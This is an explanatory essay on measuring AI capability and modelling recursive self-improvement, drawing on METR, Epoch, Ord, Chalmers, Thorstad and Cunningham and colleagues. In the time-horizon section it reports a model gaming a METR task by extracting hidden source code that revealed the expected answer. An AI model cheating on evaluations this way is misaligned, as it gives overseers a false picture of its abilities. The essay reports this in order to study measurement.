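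The scale's zero and unit are conventions, as they are for IQ. According to Lewis, GPT-5 scored 2.7 on Epoch's original scale and scores 150 on the present one. A score of 165 therefore does not mean that a model is 10 per cent more intelligent than GPT-5. Todd cites an outside estimate of about 161 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from the spring of 2026, though he was told that this was slightly too high. That estimate put Mythos roughly on trend, whereas on Anthropic's version of the index it looked like six months of progress in two months. A reader pointed out in a comment on Todd's essay that both charts used the same data from Anthropic, but one compared Mythos with models from several companies and the other only with earlier Anthropic models.

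Equal steps on the ECI are equal steps in ability only if the S-shaped curve in the formula has the same form for every benchmark. Lewis objects that other curves fit the data just as well, and that without this assumption the ECI only ranks models. A ranking can't measure the speed of progress, because a company that released a hundred small updates instead of one large one would see its models climb a hundred places in the same time. Designers also tend to build new benchmarks that distinguish between current models, so the measure changes along with the models. Epoch finds a faster trend starting in early 2024, and METR's time horizon speeds up at about the same point. Lewis thinks a fault shared by both measures could explain this, in which case the two don't corroborate each other.

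Economists who want a quantity that can grow exponentially may use e^ECI instead, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) does. Each extra ECI point then multiplies capability by about 2.7, and ten points multiply it by about 22,000. These multiples result from the choice of scale and don't show how much cleverer the models have become. The choice of scale also doesn't affect the strength of the feedback loop in the paper's model, which is the effect of better algorithms on capability multiplied by the effect of capability on research. Stretching the capability scale raises the first effect and lowers the second by the same factor.

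### The time horizon

METR's time horizon measures a model's ability by how long people take to do the tasks it can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines the 50 per cent horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR uses over a hundred self-contained tasks that a computer can mark, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to do most of these as quickly as they can and averages the times of those who succeed. Each model attempts every task six times. METR then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task, and the horizon is the length at which that chance is 50 per cent.

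A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. AI agents are usually several times faster at the tasks they complete. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and the chance on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, and a person who already knew the code would probably be quicker.

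Progress looks much faster in hours of time horizon than in ECI points, but Lewis argues that the two charts show essentially the same progress on different scales. He finds that the horizon grows roughly exponentially with a model's total score on METR's tasks. If ability were proportional to the horizon, Claude Opus 4.6 would be more than twice as capable as Opus 4.5, which was released less than three months earlier.

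The choice of tasks matters too. When METR (2026) moved to a larger suite in January, its estimate of the horizon's doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The models had not changed, but the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, and GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent. In June METR (2026) found that the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. In one task, for example, the model had extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

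In May 2026 METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. To estimate a model's time horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50 per cent, METR needs enough tasks that the model usually fails. The suite has few tasks long enough for a very capable model to usually fail them. Ord gives the length of the longest tasks as 16 hours, while Todd says 30. Beyond the longest tasks, METR would have to extend the curve past its data, and a few successes or failures could move the estimated horizon by many hours.

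*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites the news site The Information for the claim that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand and have no margins of error, so they are best taken as approximate.

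Success rates on real work are much lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that by October 2026 the company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13 per cent. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing.

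He is right about the gap, and METR itself warns that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work. METR's *Notes* report a March 2026 finding that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written code changes that pass the automatic tests in one popular benchmark. But OpenAI's figures also show rapid growth. Its October agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than its March agents did on two-to-four-hour ones. So the length of task its agents could complete at the same fairly low success rate at least doubled in seven months. A doubling every 3.6 months would have nearly quadrupled it.

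### Measures that can reach infinity

If a measure of intelligence were heading for infinity on a definite date, one might expect something impossible to happen then. Ord shows why it needn't, using a standard engineering measure, the mean time between failures. It is simplest to count in tasks. If a system completes each task with probability p, then

mean tasks between failures = 1 / (1 − p)

A system that is 90 per cent reliable averages 10 tasks between failures. At 99 per cent it averages 100, at 99.9 per cent 1,000, and at 100 per cent the number is infinite. The table shows how this number changes if reliability rises by 2.5 percentage points a year.

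| Year | Reliability | Mean tasks between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 1 | 92.5% | 13.3 |
| 2 | 95% | 20 |
| 3 | 97.5% | 40 |
| 4 | 100% | Infinite |

On its own, the last column shows growth that speeds up every year and reaches infinity in year 4, but the infinite value just means that the system stopped making mistakes on tasks of this kind. Real systems rarely become perfectly reliable, but perfect reliability isn't paradoxical.

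The infinity in the table is what physicists call a coordinate singularity, an infinity that comes from the way someone measures a thing. An essential singularity remains however they measure it. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained an infinity at the event horizon, the boundary beyond which nothing can return, and physicists took decades to establish that it was only an artefact of his coordinates. The singularity at the centre is essential, because no change of coordinates removes it.

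METR's time horizon is somewhat like a mean time between failures, so it could also go to infinity harmlessly. A model with an infinite horizon would complete the kinds of task in the benchmark with perfect reliability, however long they were. It might still be uncreative, or need far more examples than a person to learn something new. Another system might solve much harder problems with much less computing power. Ord adds that the horizon is a duration, not a speed, so there is little reason to expect a longer horizon to rapidly shorten each round of improvement.

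This matters because many people, according to Todd, expect the horizon to start growing faster than exponentially. They argue that a model with the general skills to plan and correct its errors over several weeks should be able to do so over several months. A reader of his essay objected that junior programmers who can handle a weeks-long task don't automatically become as good as senior ones at guiding a project for years. In METR's early data, which cover models released between 2019 and March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, but later models could depart from that trend. Even if they did, the horizon might only be approaching the sort of infinity shown in the table.

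### What a change of scale leaves intact

The choice of scale affects some facts about growth but not others. Let A be one measure of intelligence and B its logarithm. When A grows exponentially, B grows linearly. When A grows as e^(e^t), which eventually overtakes every exponential, B grows exponentially. Two people who use these measures can therefore disagree about whether growth is super-exponential without either having made a mistake. But if A reaches infinity on some date, B reaches it on the same date, because the logarithm of a number that grows without limit also grows without limit.

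Ord calls two measures "similar" if each grows without limit whenever the other does. The test for singular growth (growth that reaches infinity at a finite date in the model) gives the same result on all similar measures. Reliability and the mean number of tasks between failures are not similar, because reliability cannot exceed 100 per cent while the mean number of tasks can grow without limit.

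This helps theorists, who can look for a singularity without first deciding whether to use a measure or its logarithm. It is less useful to anyone looking at data, because nobody will ever record an infinite score. People may well see a growth rate rise from 10 per cent a month to 20 per cent, but a change of scale can create or remove a rise like that.

### Efficiency instead of intelligence

Many models of recursive self-improvement (RSI) avoid the problem by tracking something easier to measure. Cunningham and colleagues' model tracks algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when the same level of capability takes half as much training compute. Unlike intelligence, it has meaningful ratios. By one simple measure, the training compute needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text, efficiency rose by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 a year. The rate still depends on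 which models are measured. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the efficiency of pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of data, has grown by a factor of 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 a year for the largest.

Other models multiply efficiency by computing power to get total AI labour. If an AI that can do research as well as a person becomes 1,000 times as efficient, a laboratory can run 1,000 times as many copies on the same chips. The copies find ways to make the AI more efficient still, which makes room for more copies. Ord points out that this is an explosion of efficiency or labour, not intelligence, since the last copy is no cleverer than the first. These models therefore don't describe the explosion Good had in mind.

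Ord still thinks the models may give a lower bound on how explosive the real process would be, if their assumptions about efficiency are right. At every stage the AI could also work on becoming more intelligent, and the best strategy would presumably combine this with research on efficiency. This is a reasonable defence of the models as a guide to speed. But it gives little indication of how intelligent the resulting AI would be, and Ord says an actual intelligence explosion still needs to be modelled.

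Unlimited computing power might not be enough to produce an AI that is better than people at all intellectual work. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and Ord suggests that performance may level off on other problems. Efficiency could then go to infinity in a mathematical model while the AI remained worse than people at some kinds of intellectual work.

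### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues divide capabilities into narrow ones, which help to improve AI algorithms, and broad ones, which raise economic output. Only the narrow capabilities feed back into AI improvement, so AI's ability to improve AI could accelerate without a similar acceleration in the rest of its work.

Whether broad capabilities accelerate as well depends on how much each gain in efficiency improves them. Efficiency might double in twelve months, then in six, then in three, while the first doubling raises broad capabilities by 20 per cent, the second by 10 and the third by 5. Research on algorithms would then be accelerating sharply, but broad capabilities would keep growing at roughly the same yearly rate. Cunningham and colleagues find this plausible because computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimization problems, while a shortage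 of data may hold AI back elsewhere. They concede that dividing tasks this cleanly is a strong simplification. A "narrow" acceleration might include much of mathematics and programming, and it could eventually spread to work that is harder to check.

METR's November results partly support the distinction. According to Newsroom America, models kept improving on tasks with checkable answers but remained weaker on tasks that required judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Checkability does not explain every difference in performance, though. OpenAI's agents succeeded on their own at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models, even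 though code is relatively easy to test.

AI research includes designing evaluations, so it may require broad capabilities as well as narrow ones. If improving AI requires judgement that models still lack, better optimization alone won't keep self-improvement accelerating. A benchmark of only checkable tasks wouldn't measure this limit, because scores could keep rising while the need for people to decide what to try next held up the research.

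## Estimating whether the feedback loop sustains itself

Machines that can always design better machines may not produce an intelligence explosion, because each improvement may be smaller than the last. Good argued that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow from an ultraintelligent machine, since it could design even better machines. But if that machine designs a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, the successor designs one 5 per cent more intelligent again, and the gains keep halving, no machine will ever be more than 22 per cent more intelligent than the first, even though every machine improves on its designer and the process never ends.

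Good's conclusion doesn't follow from his premise alone. He also had to assume that the gains from each round of improvement don't shrink too quickly, and that each round is fairly short, since otherwise the result would be a long climb rather than an explosion. Both assumptions are reasonable but open to question, and only measurement can settle whether they hold for AI research.

### The proportionality thesis

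The halving gains are an example from Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, who rebuilt Good's argument in three steps. First, people will build human-level AI. Second, they will soon extend their method to build AI that is more intelligent than any person (AI+). Third, AI+ will lead to AI that is far more intelligent still (AI++). Chalmers bases the second step on the fact that people can usually improve a method, such as machine learning, once it works. He notes that some methods are exceptions. For example, the standard way to produce human-level intelligence is to have children, but better sex would not make those children more intelligent.

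The last step comes from Good, and Chalmers makes it depend on a "proportionality thesis", under which an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine that is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer can always build one that is 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, the gains never shrink and intelligence can keep rising without limit. The argument would also work with programming ability in place of general intelligence, as long as better programmers could build proportionately better programmers and other important abilities rose as well.

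Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion, but he still found an explosion plausible. If anything, he expected a 10 per cent increase in intelligence to lead to breakthroughs that would produce a further increase of more than 10 per cent. He pointed out that a relatively small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person seemed to make the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important.

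In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that this example can support so much. He objects that it comes from a single moment at the start of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, and that it switches between intelligence and design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer, and it is doubtful that anything Turing designed could design anything.

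Chalmers's argument doesn't need the thesis to hold forever. If superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence, a figure he offers as an illustration, gains of 10 per cent per generation would reach it in 49 generations. But a comparison between Turing and other people is poor evidence that the thesis would hold for 49 generations of machines.

The thesis also leaves out how long each generation takes. If each took a year, 49 of them would take nearly half a century. If each took longer than the one before, the machines would still become superintelligent, but progress would be slowing down. To address this, Chalmers adds a separate premise that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than the brain. This is a good reason to expect the steps beyond human level to be quicker than the step up to it, but not to expect each one to be quicker than the last.

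Chalmers thought a more likely obstacle to an explosion was that people, or the machines, would decide not to build the next system or would stop others from building it.

### Harder ideas and better researchers

Thorstad's main objection to the singularity hypothesis is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and those that remain are deeper and warier. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, adjusted for inflation, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Chip makers kept up Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip every two years, only by spending far more on research, because the productivity of that research fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad calls this difficulty "a feature of problems, not agents", so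 handing the research to AI wouldn't remove it.

This is a good objection to "unquestionably", but it doesn't show that progress must slow down. In Thorstad's examples, the researchers did not become several times more capable as their problems got harder. AI research, however, can produce systems that help do the research. Each discovery makes the next one harder to find, but it may also make these systems better at finding it. Whether progress slows depends on which effect is larger.

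Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites evidence that exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. But the chess and Go gains are measured in Elo ratings, which are logarithmic, and this is partly why they look linear. The strength of the feedback loop is a better subject for debate because it doesn't depend on the choice of scale.

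### Building the loop

Cunningham and colleagues start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how ideas accumulate in general. Let A be algorithmic efficiency and L the amount of research labour. In a common form of the equation,

improvement in A per year = L^λ × A^φ

Here λ describes how much extra researchers contribute, and φ, an elasticity, is the percentage change in yearly improvement when existing efficiency, A, rises by 1 per cent. Past discoveries can help researchers make new ones, which raises φ, or use up the easy ones, which lowers it.

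Suppose φ is 0.3. When A doubles, the yearly improvement rises by 23 per cent. But A is now twice as large, so its percentage growth rate falls by 38 per cent. If λ is 1, a laboratory would need 62 per cent more research labour to keep that rate steady. With a fixed staff, the rate would rise only if φ were greater than 1.

In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, φ is well below 1. Cunningham and colleagues report that it is also below 1 in studies of software and AI algorithms, including Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's 2025 report *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* An estimate below 1 means that better algorithms alone won't make research on algorithms accelerate, but it doesn't cover the case where better algorithms also produce better researchers.

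To answer that, Cunningham and colleagues add a second loop, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms. The strength of this core loop is the product of the two elasticities along it. Adding φ gives the total elasticity:

total elasticity = φ + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on improvement)

In an invented example, φ is again 0.3, and 1 per cent more efficiency makes AI 0.8 per cent more capable. If 1 per cent more capability adds 0.5 per cent to the yearly improvement, the total is 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.7. If AI becomes twice as useful in research, so that 1 per cent more capability adds 1 per cent, the total is 0.3 + 0.8 × 1.0 = 1.1.

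If the total is below 1, the growth rate falls as algorithms improve, and progress fades unless more staff or computing power comes from outside. At exactly 1, growth is exponential. Above 1, the growth rate keeps rising even without more staff or computing power from outside. The table shows how long each doubling of efficiency would take if the first took 12 months.

| Doubling of efficiency | Total elasticity 0.7 | Total elasticity 1.0 | Total elasticity 1.1 |
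|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 14.8 months | 12 months | 11.2 months |
| 3rd | 18.2 months | 12 months | 10.4 months |
| 5th | 27.6 months | 12 months | 9.1 months |
| 10th | 78 months | 12 months | 6.4 months |

In the last column φ is still only 0.3, so ideas keep getting harder to find, as Thorstad expects, but progress accelerates anyway. If the total stayed at 1.1 forever, efficiency in the model would become infinite at a finite date. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that become infinite in this way, which is a much stronger sense than Good's.

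It would be hard to tell from the early doublings that a loop had become self-sustaining. In the last column, the second doubling takes only about three weeks less than the first, and estimates of algorithmic progress are far too imprecise to detect that difference.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a similar threshold using a different method. It defines a reproduction number, like that of an epidemic, as the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which research gets harder. A small improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle if this number is above 1, and its effects die out if the number is below 1. The strength of the feedback depends partly on how much of an AI's contribution makes it into the next system, since good ideas add nothing if nobody can evaluate them or run the experiments.

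Burtsev concludes that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-amplifying loop. In the simplest version of his model, a laboratory that spends more on staff and chips progresses faster without changing its reproduction number. The length of the development cycle also limits how fast a self-amplifying loop can run. If the reproduction number is 1.2, an improvement can grow by at most a fifth per cycle, no matter how much research the laboratory does in that time.

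He also shows that several laboratories can cross the threshold together when none does so alone. Suppose two similar laboratories each have a number of 0.8 from their own feedback, and each gains another 0.3 from the other's published methods, tools and former employees. Their combined number is 1.1. A company could therefore correctly report that its own loop was too weak to sustain itself while the loop across the whole field was strong enough.

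### Automation, speed-ups and acceleration

Full automation, a large one-off speed-up and self-sustaining acceleration are three separate claims. Good treated full automation as though it guaranteed acceleration, and many people still do.

Fully automating research can speed up progress greatly without starting an acceleration that sustains itself. A hypothetical laboratory has a total elasticity of 0.7, and its efficiency has been taking 12 months to double. AI then takes over all the research and makes the laboratory ten times as fast overnight, so the next doubling takes about five weeks. But each doubling still takes 23 per cent longer than the last, and after 11 of them the laboratory is back to roughly one a year. By then efficiency has risen 2,000-fold in under four years, a gain that would have taken 38 years without the tenfold speed-up.

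Acceleration can also sustain itself without full automation, although people could easily become a bottleneck. In Cunningham and colleagues' basic model, a fixed number of people keep working alongside AI, and progress accelerates if the total elasticity is above 1.

A temporary speed-up can also come from automating part of the work. Suppose training a model involves two steps that cost the same, and AI makes one of them almost free but never improves the other. Training will still cost at least half as much as before, however good AI becomes at the first step. Some steps also have a limit on how far they can improve. Software that already uses a chip at 50 per cent of its capacity, for example, can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", during which the total elasticity may exceed 1. Even a correct finding that acceleration is self-sustaining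 now would therefore not show that it will last.

The same distinction matters for forecasts. In a METR pilot study in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that effective compute, meaning training compute combined with algorithmic efficiency, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave 8 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues list these forecasts among the best evidence for self-sustaining acceleration, along with Clark's forecast of an AI that can build its own successor. But effective compute could also grow faster because companies bought more chips, and Clark's forecast does not specify how fast such an AI would work.

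### The 15 per cent threshold

To estimate whether the loop sustains itself today, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute into a single quantity, research effort. The condition then becomes a product of three numbers:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues take efficiency to have roughly tripled each year and assume that research effort did too, which gives a return of 1. At that return, research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles to keep growth steady.

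Doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and the estimate assumes that doubling efficiency does the same. For the loop to sustain itself, a gain of 4.5 points must therefore double research effort, which is an increase of about 15 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so by this estimate Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research at least 15 per cent more productive.

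There is almost no direct evidence on whether it did. Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate from the period since February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, alongside Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Studies had not then conclusively shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. A gain of 15 per cent per point would have made the engineers more than nine times as productive.

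Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not currently strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger. They think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and even an accurate figure for engineers would overstate the gain in research, which also depends on inputs other than labour. The figure also comes from a survey published with Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8, so it doesn't quite correspond to the 16 points. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2 to 4 per cent per point over the same 16 points.

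But the average may understate the recent gain. Suppose AI contributed nothing to research over the first 8 of the 16 points, and the whole fourfold gain came from the last 8. The gain over those 8 would then be 19 per cent per point, which is above the threshold. Something like this is possible, because a model often has to reach a certain standard before it is useful in research. Cunningham and colleagues note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. This is the most serious weakness of their estimate, since whether the loop now sustains itself depends on the gain from the latest point, not the average over all 16.

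The threshold is also uncertain, because it depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving, and published estimates of that rate vary widely. If efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year instead of threefold, and research effort still triples, the threshold rises to about 18 per cent. A 2026 estimate by Anson Ho, which covers the whole process of building a model, is tenfold a year. That would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, so a gain of 9 per cent would be enough.

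On the other hand, research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If laboratories need much more effort to get the same improvement, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

Some of the assumptions behind the formula would also fail during a self-sustaining acceleration, which is the case people want to predict. For example, the return to research equals the ratio of the two growth rates only while algorithmic progress is roughly steady. The available numbers are therefore some evidence that the loop is still too weak to sustain itself, but they don't rule out that it has recently become strong enough.

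### Is the loop 5 to 10 times too weak?

Naam (2026) is more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. He cites the same model but estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas going from 9 to 15 per cent would require an increase of only about 1.7 times.

Much of this gap could come from the choice of evidence for how AI affects research. Cunningham and colleagues describe another method that uses spending instead of reported uplift. Estimates from 2023 imply that an extra ECI point is worth about as much as 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers of the old quality. Multiplying this by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers gives the effect on research as a whole.

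No laboratory publishes the share of its research budget that it spends on running AI. If the share were 10 per cent, each ECI point would add only 1.5 to 3 per cent to research effort, and the loop would be 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself, as Naam estimates. To reach the required 15 per cent, a laboratory would have to spend between half and all of its research budget on running AI. These estimates are uncertain because the 2023 figures combine separate studies of different tasks and older models, and because the calculation assumes that laboratories divide their money sensibly between people, chips for experiments and AI researchers.

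The share is also likely to rise as AI becomes more useful, so a loop that is 5 times too weak today could strengthen quickly. Naam expects AI to progress extremely fast compared with nearly any other technology, but without a sudden explosion. He also acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

### Bottlenecks: people

The loop could also weaken if one input fails to keep up with the others. Thorstad, following Aghion and his co-authors, illustrates this with an algorithm made of several processes. If the processes that take up nine-tenths of its running time speed up without limit but the rest stay as slow as before, the whole algorithm becomes at most ten times faster.

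In AI research, the slow part may be whatever AI still needs people for, such as choosing which problems to work on. METR has some evidence of this from an experiment with NanoGPT, a small language model that outside contributors try to train faster. Each 1 per cent of extra speed costs roughly $2,500 in human labour, based on interviews with these contributors. AI agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress mostly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Cunningham and his colleague Manish Shetty compare this to picking apples, where the agents quickly take those within reach and gain very little by spending more on the search.

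This is a problem for anyone who expects companies to speed up research simply by running more agents. But the evidence covers only one task, and the agents' results come from a single run. A more capable agent might find improvements that are harder to reach. Evidence on AI's research ideas is also mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which reviewers rated AI-generated ideas highly compared with those of human researchers, and a 2026 study that found AI weak at both choosing ideas and carrying them out.

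Laboratories can also hire more people. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold each year between 2023 and 2025. Hiring can keep progress going for a long time, but acceleration that needs an ever-larger staff is not self-sustaining.

### Bottlenecks: computing power for experiments

AI researchers have to test their ideas, which usually means training models. Epoch AI's Josh You estimated that only about 10 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on the final training of its products, and the rest on experiments and other training. If a company gained a million AI researchers but no additional chips, most of the researchers might have to wait to run an experiment.

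In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) calculates how much intelligence can help in such a situation. In his model, an agent tests one hypothesis at a time. A more intelligent agent picks the best hypothesis more often and otherwise picks at random, but it can't shorten the test. If one agent picks the best hypothesis 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent of the time, the first can progress at most nine times as fast. In Luuk's simulations, an agent that always chose the best available hypothesis finished in 9.4 units of time when tests were quick, and in 902 when each test took 100 times as long.

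The limit follows partly from the assumption that a cleverer researcher runs the same tests as a less clever one. In practice, good researchers also find tests that need less computing power, for example by discovering that results on a small model predict those on a large one. Luuk accepts that such limits are weaker in purely digital work. AI research is digital, but its experiments still take time and computing power, so it probably falls between his two simulations.

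The limit would be tighter if small experiments were a poor guide to large ones. They may be, since efficiency has grown faster for the largest models than for small ones. In the extreme case, better algorithms help only while there is enough training compute to use them, and capability eventually stops rising if compute stops growing. Automating research would then bring a burst of progress, after which the laboratory would have to wait for more chips.

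A good reply is that companies have looked for algorithms that work well at large scale because their compute has been growing rapidly. An AI with a fixed supply of chips would have good reason to look for algorithms that work well without more of them. Nobody knows how many such algorithms there are. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, tried to estimate from past prices how easily laboratories can substitute labour for experimental compute, but their findings were inconclusive.

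The number of chips may not stay fixed either. More capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data to make AI still more capable. Cunningham and colleagues include this economic loop in their condition, so the total could pass the threshold even if research on algorithms alone fell short. But so far investors have paid for most of the spending at AI companies, and the economic loop can't run faster than people build data centres. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

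### Bottlenecks: data

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data. Companies have become better at filtering the text they train on and have spent heavily on data for later stages of training. If he is right, an AI that invented clever new algorithms might gain little from them without better data.

Ho and co-authors, by contrast, argued in 2024 that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data, so a data shortage would hold AI back less and less. Millidge's claim can support either side. Filtering text is probably a one-time gain, but AI might be able to produce much of the later training material itself, including the simulated tasks on which models practise, and the loop would then improve data too. People are only beginning to learn how to build good practice tasks, and METR's November finding that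 models still design poor evaluations suggests that AI is not yet ready to take over this work.

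## Telling apart the forms of accelerating growth

If the feedback loop became strong enough to sustain itself, people would probably call the result an explosion, but the word covers several forms of growth. Progress might become ten times as fast and then stay at that speed. It might keep getting faster indefinitely. Or it might speed up so sharply that the equation describing it reaches infinity on a particular date. In an August 2026 paper, Ord argues that the usual way of modelling recursive self-improvement (RSI) confuses growth that keeps getting faster with growth that reaches infinity.

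### The standard equation

Most models of RSI assume that the speed of improvement depends on how capable AI already is. The simplest version is

improvement in A per year = k × A^r

Here A is capability or efficiency, k sets the overall pace, and r is the total elasticity that determines whether the loop sustains itself, but held constant.

If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to efficiency, and r equals φ + λ from Jones's equation. For example, if φ is 0.3 and λ is 0.9, r is 1.2.

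Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. When r is 1.2, this factor is about 0.87, so if the first doubling takes a year, the second takes 10.4 months and the third 9.1 months. All the doublings together take 1 / (1 − 0.87), or about 7.7 years, and at that point A is infinite. Most of the growth comes at the very end, with A at about 180 times its starting value after five years and about 137,000 times after seven.

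The infinity comes later as r falls towards 1, but the roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) showed in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* that it still occurs for any r above 1. If the first doubling takes one year, the infinity is about 15 years away when r is 1.1 and about 145 years away when r is 1.01. Under the standard equation, growth therefore cannot keep accelerating and stay finite.

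Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field takes the infinity literally, but an equation can still be useful if it fits part of the process. He cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found in 1993 that over the last million years the human population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size, which is the standard equation with r equal to 2. World population growth has slowed since its peak in the 1960s, so the equation eventually failed, but by then it had roughly described a very long stretch of history.

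### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Ord's first objection is that the standard equation is only one of many possible. If the yearly improvement were instead proportional to A × log A, which grows faster than A, the percentage growth rate would keep rising without limit. A would eventually overtake every exponential but never become infinite.

If A starts at 2 and the first doubling takes a year, the next three take 7 months, 5 months and just under 4 months. The doubling times shrink towards zero, but so slowly that their sum has no upper limit. The table shows how many doublings A has completed under three different equations.

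| Year | Improvement proportional to A | Proportional to A × log A | Proportional to A^1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 31 | 7.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 127 | 17 |
| 8 | 8 | 255 | Infinite |

In this example, the growth that never reaches infinity is far ahead of the growth that does until the last thousandth of a second before the singularity. But this depends on the starting value. If A started at 1,000, the A × log A equation would produce only 9 or 10 doublings by year seven. Whether an equation has a singularity is a poor guide to how fast its solution grows over the years people want to forecast.

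There is a general test for telling these equations apart. If f(A) is the speed of improvement at level A, then a small gain dA takes dA / f(A) units of time. Adding up these times all the way from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives

time to reach infinity = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to ∞

The growth is singular if this total is finite and f(A) never falls to zero along the way. Ord calls the first requirement the blow-up condition. The equation with A^1.2 meets it, but the equation with A × log A doesn't.

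Moravec had found the same boundary in 2003. An extra factor of roughly log x produced what he called a "vastly fast double exponential" with no singularity. When he squared the logarithmic factor, the singularity returned.

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and writer most people associate with the technological singularity, claimed in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) that technology grows doubly exponentially, meaning that the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially. In a 2005 appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, he showed that growth equations with any exponent above 1 lead to a mathematical singularity, but he rejected them because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy.

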